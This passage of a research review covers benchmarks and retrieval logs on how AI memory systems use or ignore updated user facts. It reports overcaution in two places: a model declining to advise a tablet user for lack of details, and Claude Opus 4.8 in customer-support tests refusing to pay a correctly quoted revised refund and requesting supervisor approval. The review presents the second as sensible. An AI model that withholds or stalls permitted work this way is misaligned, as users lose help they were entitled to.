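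Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 69% at least limits how many cases can be unreasonable, because a model that read the whole history found the intended change in roughly two thirds of the propagated cases without being told what it was.

### How reliable the grades are

To check the judge, Chao and colleagues graded 240 answers by hand, half from Gemini 3.1 Pro and half from GPT-5.4. The judge's grades matched theirs on 95.8% of the answers. In eight of the ten disagreements, the judge failed an answer that they had passed.

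Seven of those eight were on dependent tasks, where the judge accepted no bad answers. The error rates imply that people accepted 42 of the 80 answers to these tasks, while the judge accepted 35. If the judge missed the same share of good answers throughout the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro's true scores on dependent tasks would be about 85% instead of 71%, and 66% instead of 55%. Its scores on the state questions are close to these, at 92% and 69%, so grading errors could explain most of the best model's gap between recognition and action. This correction is rough because it rests on 42 answers from two models. Qwen3.5-27B would still have a wide gap, since its 39% would rise only to about 47%.

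Because the benchmark also fails vague answers, a low score on dependent tasks combines stale answers with unhelpful ones. Xiong and colleagues describe a user who no longer carries a computer, works on whatever tablet is available, and asks whether to buy a software license that works on only one machine. The model had the updated fact in its input, with the old one removed, but it declined to advise because it lacked details about the user's software and finances. That answer failed, although it wasn't based on an outdated belief.

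One Gemini model judged the answers, and another wrote the questions and also scored highest. This could reflect favoritism, but the manual check showed little sign of it. The judge agreed with people on 96.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and 95.0% of GPT-5.4's, a difference far too small to explain the 40-point gap between their overall scores.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Chao and colleagues tested this by running two smaller models five times on 20 cases of each type. The standard deviation of overall accuracy was between 1.7 and 4.7 points, and scores on stale-premise requests stayed near zero in every run.

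### How the cases differ from real use

In all 400 STALE cases, the old fact is no longer true. An assistant that doubted everything in its memory could pass every state question by replying that the fact may have changed. STALE therefore can't detect over-revision, and a system tuned to score well on it might become annoying to use.

A test for over-revision needs cases in which some beliefs should survive the change. In *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases, called StateChangeBench, 17 of which include such beliefs. With the full context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had an error rate of 33.8% for keeping beliefs that had lost their support and 12.1% for dropping beliefs that still held. On this small set, over-revision was less common than failing to revise, but still common enough to matter.

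In some ways STALE is harder than real conversation. Someone who moves to another city will usually mention it more than once and talk about local shops and weather in later chats, but STALE's screening removes those further clues. People also tend to explain themselves. For example, a cyclist with a broken leg may well complain about having to take the bus.

In other ways it is easier. Each history contains only one change, which still applies when the questions are asked. The unrelated conversations come from another dataset and do not describe the same person, so they contain fewer plausible distractions than a real user's history would. Language models wrote the remarks and the conversations around them, and Chao and colleagues acknowledge that these may not resemble what people type.

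STALE also has no human score for comparison. The reviewers confirmed that the conflicts make sense, but they saw the two remarks side by side with an explanation of how they were related. Nobody measured how often a person who had read 50 conversations would remember the cast when asked about tomorrow's meeting. A perfect score may not be a realistic target, especially for the propagated cases.

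### Which models the scores describe

The most recent models in the original tests, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, date from February and March 2026. As of early December, nobody appears to have published full-history STALE scores for the frontier models released since then. In November, Wang and colleagues, who built StateChangeBench, used STALE to compare memory systems, and their own system scored 52.0%. They ran all the systems on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the result is weak evidence of what the strongest current models can do.

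Newer models probably score higher, but the existing results give no good basis for estimating how much. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2% overall and GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%, although they were released within about a month of each other. Such a large gap between two leading models suggests that performance on STALE depends on something more specific than general ability, possibly how long a model reasons before answering or how readily it questions a request as a result of its training.

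## Logs of memory systems: was the update retrieved, and was it used?

Researchers log what the search returned so they can distinguish retrieval failures from failures after retrieval. For each question, they record whether the new entry was in the results, whether the old entry was there too, how high each ranked, and whether the answer was right.

Chao and colleagues kept a log of this kind for LightMem, the highest-scoring of the five existing memory systems they tested on STALE. LightMem condenses conversations into short entries and revises its long-term store offline. The log covers the top 20 entries LightMem retrieved for each question. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the answer.

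### LightMem on 400 cases

The published percentages convert into whole numbers of STALE's 400 cases:

| Outcome | State questions | Stale-premise requests | Dependent tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New entry retrieved, answer right | 136 | 3 | 58 |
| New entry retrieved, answer wrong | 174 | 307 | 213 |
| New entry missed, answer right | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| New entry missed, answer wrong | 78 | 90 | 125 |

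The search returned the new entry for 77.5% of state questions and stale-premise requests, and for 67.8% of dependent tasks. When it did, the answer still failed on 56.1% of state questions, 99.0% of stale-premise requests and 78.6% of dependent tasks. These failures after retrieval made up 63% to 77% of all errors, depending on question type. The judge was somewhat strict on dependent tasks, so perhaps a dozen of the 213 failures there were acceptable answers.

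The old entry was usually retrieved as well. For state questions, both entries were in the results 71.0% of the time. The old entry ranked first in 88.2% of cases and the new one in 5.2%, because these questions use wording similar to the old entry's. Dependent tasks don't, and the two entries ranked first at closer rates, 25.5% for the old and 20.2% for the new. Yet the failure rate was higher on these tasks than on state questions, so the old entry's lead in the ranking can't fully explain the failures.

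LightMem could also have resolved the conflict earlier, when it wrote the new entry to memory. It compared each new entry with the most similar existing ones, and the outdated entry was among the top three in 60.5% of cases. It flagged only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update. If both percentages refer to the same 400 cases, LightMem compared the two entries but left the old one unchanged in about 234 cases, revised it in about 8, and never compared them in the remaining 158.

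At that stage, the system had no question that could favor the old fact and no long history to search, yet it almost never acted on the conflict. Leaving the entry alone may be defensible in the cyclist's case, but half of the STALE cases are same-attribute conflicts, where the old entry needs at least a note that it is out of date.

### A move from Seattle to Austin

In one logged case, a user said, "I've been based in Seattle for the last few years," and later mentioned settling into a new place in Austin and setting up utilities. LightMem stored entries about the Austin address, the utilities and nearby services. At write time, it listed the Seattle entry as a candidate for revision, but later searches could still retrieve it.

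The assistant answered the state question correctly, saying that the user had moved to Austin. In the stale-premise request, the user asked for neighborhood resources in Seattle, and the assistant began with advice about Seattle. The search had ranked the Seattle entry first and the best Austin entry tenth. The assistant also failed the dependent task, but there the 20 retrieved entries included no updated evidence about Austin. The same memory store thus produced a correct answer, a failure after retrieval and a retrieval failure, depending on the wording of the question.

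Another case casts doubt on whether a rank of tenth explains the Seattle advice. A user who normally saw friends twice a week started working night shifts, which left one free evening a week. When a request assumed two meetups, the new entry ranked second, but the answer failed. When the user asked about committing to sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening, the new entry ranked fourth, yet the assistant correctly warned against it.

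The failed answer in that case acknowledged the night shifts, and an answer that acknowledges the new situation passes under STALE's grading rules, so the judge may have been wrong to fail it. Such mistakes seem too rare to explain a 99.0% failure rate. Chao and colleagues manually checked 80 answers to stale-premise requests and found only one that the judge had wrongly failed.

### What better retrieval could achieve

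The log also allows a rough estimate of how much perfect retrieval would help. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the search returns the new entry, $a_1$ the accuracy when it does, and $a_0$ the accuracy when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a_1 + (1 - r)\,a_0$$

For state questions, $r$ is 0.775, $a_1$ is 136/310, or 43.9%, and $a_0$ is 12/90, or 13.3%. Together these give LightMem's actual accuracy of 37%. If the search always returned the new entry and the reader used it no better than before, accuracy would rise only to $a_1$, about 44%. By the same calculation, accuracy would rise from 15.5% to about 21% on dependent tasks and from 0.75% to 1% on stale-premise requests.

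If instead the search stayed the same but the reader answered correctly whenever it received the new entry, accuracy would be 80.5% on state questions, 77.5% on stale-premise requests and about 69% on dependent tasks. No reader is perfect, but this system could gain far more from using the results better than from finding more updates.

The estimate for perfect retrieval assumes that the reader would do as well on the cases the search missed as on those it found. This is probably optimistic, because when an update has little obvious connection to the question, the search is more likely to miss it and the reader is more likely to overlook its relevance. However, "perfect" here means only that the new entry is among the 20 results. If the search also ranked it first, or left out the old entry, that might change how well the reader uses it. We can't tell from the log, because testing this requires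 an experiment that changes the retrieved entries and holds everything else fixed.

### An old and weak reader

Chao and colleagues ran every memory system on GPT-4o-mini because most of the systems use it by default and because a common model makes the memory designs easier to compare. GPT-4o-mini came out in 2024 and was already a weak model when they published these results in May 2026. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed, and its top row is for GPT-4o-mini reading the history directly.

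| System | Same-attribute: state | Propagated: state | Same-attribute: premise | Propagated: premise | Same-attribute: task | Propagated: task | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory system | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
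| Zep | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| A-MEM | 13.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.1 |

Only LightMem clearly beat GPT-4o-mini with the history in its input. The other four systems did worse than this baseline on state questions, which suggests that they lost or buried some of the relevant evidence. The reader's weakness isn't the only limit, because Chao and colleagues' own prototype, which decides at write time which memories are still valid, scored 68.0% with the same model.

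A stronger reader, the model that answers from the memories, would probably fail less often after retrieval. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can check this, because it tests whether memories of a user's past views distort the answers of different readers. In one of its five tasks, the user's preference changes and the assistant has to follow the new one. For example, a user who once disliked music theory later wants to study chord progressions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash built the memories in advance, so the reader could change while the model that built the memories stayed the same.

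With the A-MEM system, the search returned both the old and the new preference in about 99% of cases. When given both, Qwen3-8B, a small model from 2025, answered correctly in 24% of cases and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 73%. As expected, most errors followed the outdated preference, as did about 65% of all Qwen3-8B's answers and 24% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. Using the better model therefore eliminated most, but not all, of the failures after retrieval.

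### Other logs of changed facts

Xiang and colleagues' main result is that 61% to 62% of errors came after retrieval for Mem0, A-MEM and LightMem, with Qwen3-8B as the reader. This is close to the share in the STALE log, but it covers all five tasks. Three of those require the assistant to set a memory aside or limit its influence, for instance when a user likes a city but is asking whether it is the capital. The figure is therefore only indirect evidence about updating.

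In their breakdown of changed preferences, Mem0's search sometimes returned only the new preference. Qwen3-8B was then right 53% of the time, compared with 26% when the search also returned the old one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 70% and 56%. This suggests that retrieving the old preference makes the models less accurate. The log doesn't prove this, because the cases in which Mem0 returned only the new preference may also have been easier.

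*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) examined actions instead of answers, in July 2026 tests where an AI agent used software tools to handle customer support, IT operations and personal scheduling. In the hardest tests, a user established a fact, such as an agreed refund, and revised it in a later session. The agent then had to act on the latest value. With gpt-4.1-mini as the agent and similarity search as its memory, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 tests. The agent acted on it in 30 of those tests and did not act on it in the other 25 (45%).

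That 45% is an upper bound because the software counted a value as used only if the exact value appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person reviewed 100 episodes and disagreed with the software on seven. In all seven, the agent had used the value but the software had missed it, usually because the agent had reformatted it. Replacing keyword search with embeddings reduced the rate only from 53% to 45%, so better search did little to improve use.

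The same model did much better with the full transcripts in order, completing at least 95% of these tasks in every domain, though the whole history was short. So gpt-4.1-mini could tell which value was the latest, and its errors came at least partly from how retrieval presented the evidence. Mishra and Mishra note that the old and new values appeared together without timestamps or sources to help the agent choose.

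Newer models also failed some tests. On the customer-support tests with changed facts, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded 100% of the time with the full history and 75% with similarity search. These rates do not separate failures to retrieve the update from failures to use it. They also vary a good deal between runs. On the same tests, gpt-4.1-mini succeeded 45%, 90% and 75% of the time in three runs with different random seeds.

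Even with the full history, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in only 75% of the customer-support tests. Mishra and Mishra found that it quoted the revised refund correctly but declined to pay it because the amount "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". It asked for a supervisor's approval instead. In a log, this would look as if the model had ignored the update, even though it gave a sensible reason for not acting on it.

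In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six memory systems on the simulated histories of 12 users, each about 204,000 tokens long. They measured how often the top three retrieved results included the memory that supported the right answer. For questions about facts that had changed, this rate ranged from 20% with Mem0 to 78% with LangMem. Accuracy ranged from 12% with Mem0 to 50% with LangMem.

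Tao and colleagues measure failures after retrieval by subtracting accuracy from the retrieval rate. The result is a minimum, because some correct answers may not have depended on the retrieved memory. For LangMem, the difference is about 29% of all questions, so at least 37% of the answers were wrong when the right memory was in the top three. Across the six systems, this minimum share of wrong answers ranges from 27% to 39%, and it varies much less than the rate at which the systems find the update.

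LangMem's results also show a possible drawback of favoring recent information. The benchmark includes later statements that are false and should not overwrite a stable fact. LangMem was the most accurate system on real changes, at 50%, but it scored only 19% on these false contradictions. The memory with the true fact was in its top three results for 32% of those questions, so the system may have over-revised at write time, replacing or burying correct entries.

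Some benchmarks of changing information can't be used in this comparison. Tao and colleagues classify BeliefShift, for example, as an end-to-end test that covers changes over time. Because it scores the system's final output, its scores can't distinguish an update that wasn't retrieved from one that was retrieved but not used.

### Tests where the search is the main problem

Other studies find that most errors come from retrieval. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, tested all nine combinations of three ways of storing conversations and three ways of searching them. GPT-5-mini answered 1,540 LoCoMo questions using the top five search results. Retrieval failures accounted for 11% to 46% of all questions, depending on the combination, and failures to use a relevant memory for only 4% to 8%. Changing the search method shifted accuracy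 by 14 to 23 points, while changing the storage method shifted it by 3 to 8.

Their definition of retrieval failure is broad, since it includes cases where the store had already lost the necessary detail. But the definition doesn't explain the low rate of failed use. When the search found the necessary information, the reader, GPT-5-mini, answered only about 8% to 12% of questions incorrectly.

*Mem2ActBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also identifies retrieval as the main bottleneck. In its 400 tasks, an assistant must fill in the details of a software command from things the user mentioned earlier. With the best ordinary search, the assistant's F1 score, which measures how closely its details match the correct ones, was 30.7 out of 100. Supplying exactly the right memories raised the score to 53.8.

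That gain of 23 points is large, but it is only a third of the gap between 30.7 and a perfect score. The rest of the gap remained when the assistant had all the right memories. Some of it may reflect strict matching of details, so 100 may not be attainable. The experiment shows that retrieval matters a great deal, but it does not show that retrieval causes most of the errors. Shen and colleagues also removed strongly contradictory statements from the histories, while keeping legitimate changes such as a series of home addresses, so their tasks contain less conflict than STALE's.

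STALE itself reports the most direct challenge to the LightMem log. In a preliminary study, Xiang and colleagues ran Mem0 on samples from STALE, LongMemEval, LoCoMo and PersonaMem, a test of personalization. On each of the four, Mem0 got between 47% and 66% of all questions wrong because its search had not returned enough evidence. It got only another 6% to 14% wrong despite having enough evidence.

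Differences in method probably explain part of the conflict with Chao and colleagues' results. Xiang and colleagues configured Mem0 to retrieve ten entries and asked a model whether these contained *sufficient* evidence for the answer. The LightMem log covered 20 entries and recorded only whether the new evidence appeared among them, an easier condition to meet. The systems also differ, and one that seldom retrieves an update will make few errors after retrieving it. The proportion of errors that follow retrieval therefore depends heavily on search quality. The reader's error rate when it has the update is a better measure of whether it can revise a belief.

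### Recalling a fact and replacing one

By that measure, updating looks harder than plain recall. GPT-5-mini failed on roughly 8% to 12% of LoCoMo questions when retrieval had not failed. Tao and colleagues tested memory systems that appear to run on the same model, and at least 27% to 39% of answers about changed facts were wrong when the right memory was in the top three. The benchmarks differ in their histories, systems and grading, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

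A comparison within Tao and colleagues' benchmark supports the same conclusion. Some questions concern preferences that hold under different conditions, and the assistant has to say which condition goes with a given preference. Both memories remain true, so neither replaces the other. For four of the six systems, the minimum failure rate after retrieval was between 5% and 12% on these questions, compared with 27% to 39% on changed facts. LangMem and Memobase, which rarely found the relevant memory, had higher minimums of 23% and 19%, but these were still below their own rates for changed facts.

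A likely reason is that a recall question usually has one relevant entry, while a changed fact leaves two that seem to answer the question. This would also explain why the studies of plain recall find few failures after retrieval. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models use relevant context effectively once they have it, but LoCoMo rarely gives a model two incompatible versions of the same fact.

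Most of these comparisons involve changes that the user states fairly openly, such as a new refund or a new taste in music. For implicit updates, the only detailed log is for LightMem and GPT-4o-mini. Its high failure rates reflect both a harder problem and a weaker reader, so we can't infer from them how often a current model would fail on the cyclist's commute with both notes in its input.

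## Controlled experiments that change only the retrieved evidence

To find out why a model answers incorrectly even when the updated entry has been retrieved, researchers ask the same model the same question twice and change one thing in the retrieved text. If the answer is outdated only when the text includes the old entry, the old entry is the cause.

These experiments need many pairs of old and new facts with clear right answers, so most use explicit updates about public figures, software settings or invented preferences.

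### A task in which the later fact wins

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) introduced a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench. In one of its tasks, FactConsolidation, the model receives a numbered list of short facts in which later facts contradict earlier ones. Under the task's instructions, a higher number means a newer fact, and the newest one counts. Each contradicting fact is a false rewrite of a true fact earlier in the list.

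The lists range from about 6,000 to 262,000 tokens. *Single-hop* questions require one fact, such as the country where a tool originated. *Multi-hop* questions require several facts, such as who somebody's spouse was and where that spouse died.

Some of the official answers break the task's rule that a higher-numbered fact replaces a lower-numbered one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?*, wrote a simple program with no language model that keeps only the highest-numbered fact about each subject and relation and looks up the answer. It answered 80.25% of the 800 questions correctly. For 67 of the 158 questions it missed, the program could reach the official answer only through overwritten facts. One question asks for the capital of the country where a footballer's sport began, which, according to the list, is India. The official answer is New Delhi,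 as given in fact 158, even though fact 341 changes the capital to Grosseto.

A model that follows the instructions perfectly gets such questions wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.7% on the questions the program solved and 10.4% on the other 67. Sixty of those 67 are multi-hop questions, about a third of the multi-hop questions on the longest list. A low multi-hop score on that list is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps using old facts. The program answered all 100 single-hop questions on the shortest list correctly, so they don't have this problem.

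### Swapping one fact out of four

*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used those 100 questions for its main experiments. For 74 of them, the list contains both an old and a new version of the fact. The other 26 involve no contradiction.

The first experiment varied how much text a keyword search passed to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024. With room for 64 tokens, or about four facts, the model answered 45% of the questions correctly. With room for 512 tokens, or about 34 facts, it answered 32% correctly. The retrieved text always included the newest version of the relevant fact, so retrieval failures can't explain the drop.

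The smaller searches had also retrieved the old version for all 74 contradictory questions, so the larger searches did not introduce it. The extra facts, mostly irrelevant, seem to have made a difficult choice harder. Accuracy fell from 25.7% to 12.2% on the contradictory questions and from 100% to 88.5% on the other 26. With a longer list of 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell similarly, from 69% to 58%.

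The main experiment isolates the effect of including the old fact. For each of the 74 contradictory questions, Poikarayil and colleagues prepared two inputs of four facts each. One contained the newest version of the fact and three unrelated facts. The other replaced one of the unrelated facts with the old version. The instructions were the same, and the average lengths of the two types of input differed by less than one token.

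Qwen2.5-7B answered all 74 questions correctly when the input contained only the updated fact, and 33 (44.6%) when it also contained the older fact. Qwen3-14B, a newer and larger model run with reasoning turned off, went from 74 to 65 (87.8%). For example, both models named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* when given only that update, but switched to Pierre Beaumarchais when the input also contained the older fact. All 50 answers that became wrong gave the old value.

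Since everything else stayed the same, the old fact caused these errors. It is less certain how often this would happen elsewhere, because both models come from one family, all the questions share one list, and the researchers had used the same 74 questions to develop their instructions.

### When the old fact is also the true one

The old facts in this task benefit from agreeing with what the model learned in training, as well as from being in the input. The new ones are often absurd. After the swap, Qwen2.5-7B gave Australia's capital as Canberra instead of Oderzo, and Elvis Presley's spouse as Priscilla Presley instead of Charles the Bold. Poikarayil and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't show that age alone causes the effect.

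An earlier version of their experiment suggests how much a model's training affects its use of new facts. The instructions encouraged the model to answer "unknown" when unsure. When the input contained only the newest fact, Qwen2.5-7B answered "unknown" to 46 of the 74 contradictory questions, but it correctly answered 25 of the 26 questions outside that group. Since the input included no older version of any fact, the most likely reason for the difference is that the 74 new facts conflicted with what the model had learned in training.

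Under the final instructions, which did not encourage answering "unknown", the same clash alone did not cause errors. The model gave the new value every time unless the old one was also in the input. So the stale answers seem to come from the old value being both familiar and present in the input.

Training can leave a model favoring an outdated fact over a newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested four open models on what they had learned in training and found cases where they gave an outdated fact even though another prompt could elicit the newer one. Adding a date to the start of the prompt recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of those cases.

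*When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026) tested less famous facts, which gives some idea of how an old value affects answers when training reinforces it less. The test used 130 changed values, such as settings, from fixes to open-source software. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, received either the current value alone or a sentence of the form "was A; is now B". Accuracy was 95.4% with the current value alone and 84.6% with the history included. The share of answers that contained only the old value rose from 0.8% to 14.6%.

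The model may have seen some of this software in training, but it probably had no strong expectation about most of the values. The sentence also made clear which value was old. A small model can therefore be misled by an old value even when it is clearly labeled. The loss here was 11 points instead of 55, but the models and tasks differ, so the two are only loosely comparable.

The smaller loss is probably the better guide for an assistant's memory. No model learned in training how a particular user gets to work, so an old note about cycling has no support from training.

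### Two versions and no date

*StaleBench* uses 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team an athlete plays for or the holder of an office, instead of invented contradictions. The dates come from Wikidata, a public database. *StaleBench* states each version of a fact in a short present-tense sentence and stores its year separately. The results below cover the 468 facts that were not used for tuning.

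Ordinary similarity search ranked a stale version first for 53% of questions. The benchmark also reports *contamination@k*, the share of questions for which the top $k$ results contain both a current and a stale version of the fact. A system could lower its contamination by deleting the current version, so the measure is useful only alongside a check that the current version is still there.

The benchmark compares memory policies that range from keeping everything to keeping one version of each fact. Keeping one version requires the system to recognize when two sentences concern the same fact. The methods for this include:

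- a similarity threshold
- an exact match on the subject's full name
- approximate name matching
- approximate name matching with a list of known short forms
- an ideal version that always knows which sentences belong together

When every sentence used full names, exact matching ranked the current version first for 97.2% of questions, close to the 97.9% for the ideal version of the method. When later sentences used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, exact matching fell to 16.9%, and the method using a similarity threshold fell from 85.9% to 51.3%. Approximate matching did better, at 71.4%, or 77.6% with the list of short forms. Even for explicit updates, then, much of the problem is recognizing that two notes concern the same thing.

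The reader tests used full names. Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6 received the top five results from each policy, with or without the years. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Current version ranked first | Contamination@5 | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, years | GLM, years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46.4 | 97.4 | 55.8 | 61.1 | 95.9 | 95.7 |
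| Keep everything, re-sort top results by date | 92.5 | 97.4 | 32.9 | 67.7 | 95.7 | 94.4 |
| Overwrite if similar enough | 85.9 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 87.2 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Match names when searching, keep everything | 98.9 | 99.8 | 32.7 | 68.4 | 98.3 | 95.7 |
| Match names when searching and storing, overwrite | 98.9 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 97.2 |

The last two policies form a controlled pair because they returned the same top result for all 468 questions and differed only in the other four results. Without years, keeping the old versions lowered Qwen's score by 65.6 points and GLM's by 29.5, a difference that a developer who checked only the top result would have missed.

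However, this gap doesn't measure the same thing as the swap between four facts. Without years, the model reads that Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe and that he plays for TotalEnergies, with neither marked as newer. Unless it already knows the answer, it has to guess. With no retrieved text, Qwen gave the current value for only 8.8% of questions and GLM for 24.4%. The large gaps therefore mostly reflect missing information. In FactConsolidation, the model could tell from the numbers and instructions which fact was newer, so a wrong answer meant it had failed to use that information.

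The gap disappeared for Qwen and shrank to 1.5 points for GLM when the years were shown. Showing the years also changed which policy looked best. Keeping everything now beat overwriting by similarity, which had sometimes discarded or failed to replace the right version.

Dates help only if they are available and correct. Some memory products, including the versions of Mem0 in these tests, don't return a date showing when a fact was valid. When *StaleBench* shuffled the dates, re-sorting by date ranked the current version first for only 48.4% of questions, about as often as plain similarity search. Shuffling the order in which facts arrived hurt the overwriting policies to a similar degree, because they keep whichever fact arrived last.

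### Where the old fact sits

When the sentences had no years, re-sorting them by date made Qwen less accurate because it moved the current version farther from the question. The prompt listed results from most to least relevant and ended with the question, so putting the current version at the top left stale versions closer to the question.

*StaleBench* tested this directly by giving the readers one or two sentences in a fixed order. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

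| Reader's input | Qwen, no years | GLM, no years | Qwen, years | GLM, years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current version only | 99.1 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 98.5 |
| Stale version, then current | 85.0 | 63.7 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Current version, then stale | 31.4 | 59.2 | 92.5 | 93.8 |
| Stale version only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Without years, Qwen mostly gave whichever value came last, while order made little difference to GLM. Averaged over the two orders, Qwen was right 58% of the time and GLM 61%, only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

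Reversing the order of the same five results raised Qwen's accuracy with re-sorting from 32.9% to 70.3%. Sorting by date can therefore help or hurt depending on the order in which a developer pastes the results into the prompt. This order made no difference to the policies that kept only one version of each fact.

When facts were labeled with years, a single stale sentence lowered scores by at most five points in either order. This is the best available estimate of the effect of an old fact when its age is clear and the new fact is plausible. Qwen3-14B is about the same size as Qwen2.5-14B but lost 12 points in FactConsolidation, which supports the idea that much of the harm in that task came from training. The comparison can't confirm this because the two tests also differ in other ways, such as using years instead of serial numbers.

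Position can still matter when the text explicitly marks a value as old. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) wrote dialogues in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or ways of learning. In one experiment, the user later mentions an old preference and adds that it no longer applies. Guo and colleagues placed this remark either 20 to 32 or 2 to 8 messages before the question, swapping it with a neutral remark so that both versions of the dialogue contained the same messages. The question asked for the most recent explicit update.

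Across 600 pairs of dialogues, moving the remark closer raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-7B answered with the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version. Age, repetition and training can't explain the increase for Qwen, because the two versions differ only in where the remarks appear.

The effect depends on the model and the type of dialogue. In a second set of dialogues, worded by language models and covering more topics, Qwen's rate rose only from 21.7% to 27.8%. Llama 3.1 8B showed no increase, and GPT-4o again gave no old values. Position therefore causes stale answers in some small models, but it is not a general explanation.

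### Many old values, or one old value repeated

Psychologists call it *proactive interference* when earlier memories disrupt recall of later ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of it for language models by giving them a stream of items with changing values and asking only for each item's last value. Accuracy fell steadily toward zero as the number of updates grew, even though the final values came just before the question. The wrong answers were overwritten values, and telling the models to ignore earlier input helped little.

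Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models sequences that assigned up to 300 successive values to each of 46 categories, such as musical instruments, then asked for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, average accuracy was 94% on both questions. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. People usually show the opposite pattern, in which new information disrupts old memories more than the reverse.

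Longer sequences also contain more text, so the drop from 94% to 3% combines the effects of repetition and length. Length can't explain the difference between 25% and 3%, because both questions followed the same sequences. When models failed to give the latest value, 56% of their errors were earlier values from the right category, and most of the rest were failures to give any value. Only 0.2% were values that had never appeared.

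Models differed widely in how well they recalled the latest values. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170 and OpenAI's older o1 scored 22. But o1 could recall every first value even after 300 changes, so its low score was not simply the result of losing track of a long input.

Guo and colleagues separated the effect of repeated updates from that of dialogue length. They wrote 36 long dialogues in which a record, such as a meeting room, went through 256 old values before its current one. In the control dialogues, neutral messages replaced the old values. GPT-4o answered all 36 controls correctly. With the old values present, it gave an old value in 32 dialogues and the current one in 4, even when allowed a sentence of reasoning. On these same simple, explicit updates, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which reasoned at greater length, answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek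 V4 Pro answered 34 correctly.

A person's job or address is unlikely to change 256 times, so results for small numbers of changes are more relevant to personal memory. In a simpler test with two, four or eight old values, 331 of Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were old values of the right variable. The model gave the most recent old value more often than chance would predict. In sequences with few changes, Chattaraj and Raj instead found that the old values given as answers came mostly from early in the sequence. The studies used different formats, and neither explains why the results differ.

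The answer format can also hide these errors. On another benchmark of changing preferences, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time whether it chose from a list or answered in its own words. But old preferences made up 29% of its errors when it chose from a list and 82% when it answered in its own words. Multiple-choice tests may therefore underestimate how often an assistant would use an old fact in conversation.

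Repeating an old value creates a different problem, because a repeat can mean that the value has changed back. Yadav tested a memory system that replaces old values with new ones. After each value had changed from A to B, the system's answers were 98.5% correct. When the original statement of A was repeated, as if someone had reopened an old document, accuracy fell to 10.8% because the system treated the repeat as a new change.

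The sequence A, B, A could come from someone rereading an old file, in which case B is current, or from a project that went back to A. Yadav points out that no fixed rule using only the values and their order can be right in both cases. A memory system would need to record whether each message reports a change or merely mentions a value, because even a better reader couldn't tell from the values and their order alone.

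Guo and colleagues' dialogues had the same ambiguity. In the original wording, the user repeated an old preference shortly before the question without saying that it was old. Qwen2.5-7B then answered with an old value 84.8% of the time, and GPT-4o 19.0%. When the user called the preference an earlier choice, the rates fell to 25.5% and zero. Many of the original answers may therefore have come from reasonable readings of an unclear remark.

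### When nobody announces the change

These experiments mostly test conflicts between two values for the same attribute, with the new value stated outright. The implicit updates closest to this setup are those that also change the value of a single attribute. For example, a message about utilities in Portland may imply that the user has moved there. Once the reader model infers the move, it has to choose between two cities, just as it would if the move were stated, and dates and position could affect that choice in the same way.

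Contamination@5 can miss propagated conflicts. A note about a broken leg is not another version of a note about cycling to work, so if the search returned both, contamination@5 would be zero even though the input contains a stale memory. Dates don't show that one note bears on the other, so the near-complete recovery with dates in *StaleBench* is no reason to expect similar recovery in this case.

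The results on position may help explain why stale-premise requests are so hard. A request for a scenic bike route restates the old fact in the question, as close to the answer as possible, without marking it as old. Deleting the cycling note from memory would still leave that fact in the request. This link is only plausible, since none of these experiments tested implicit updates in that form.

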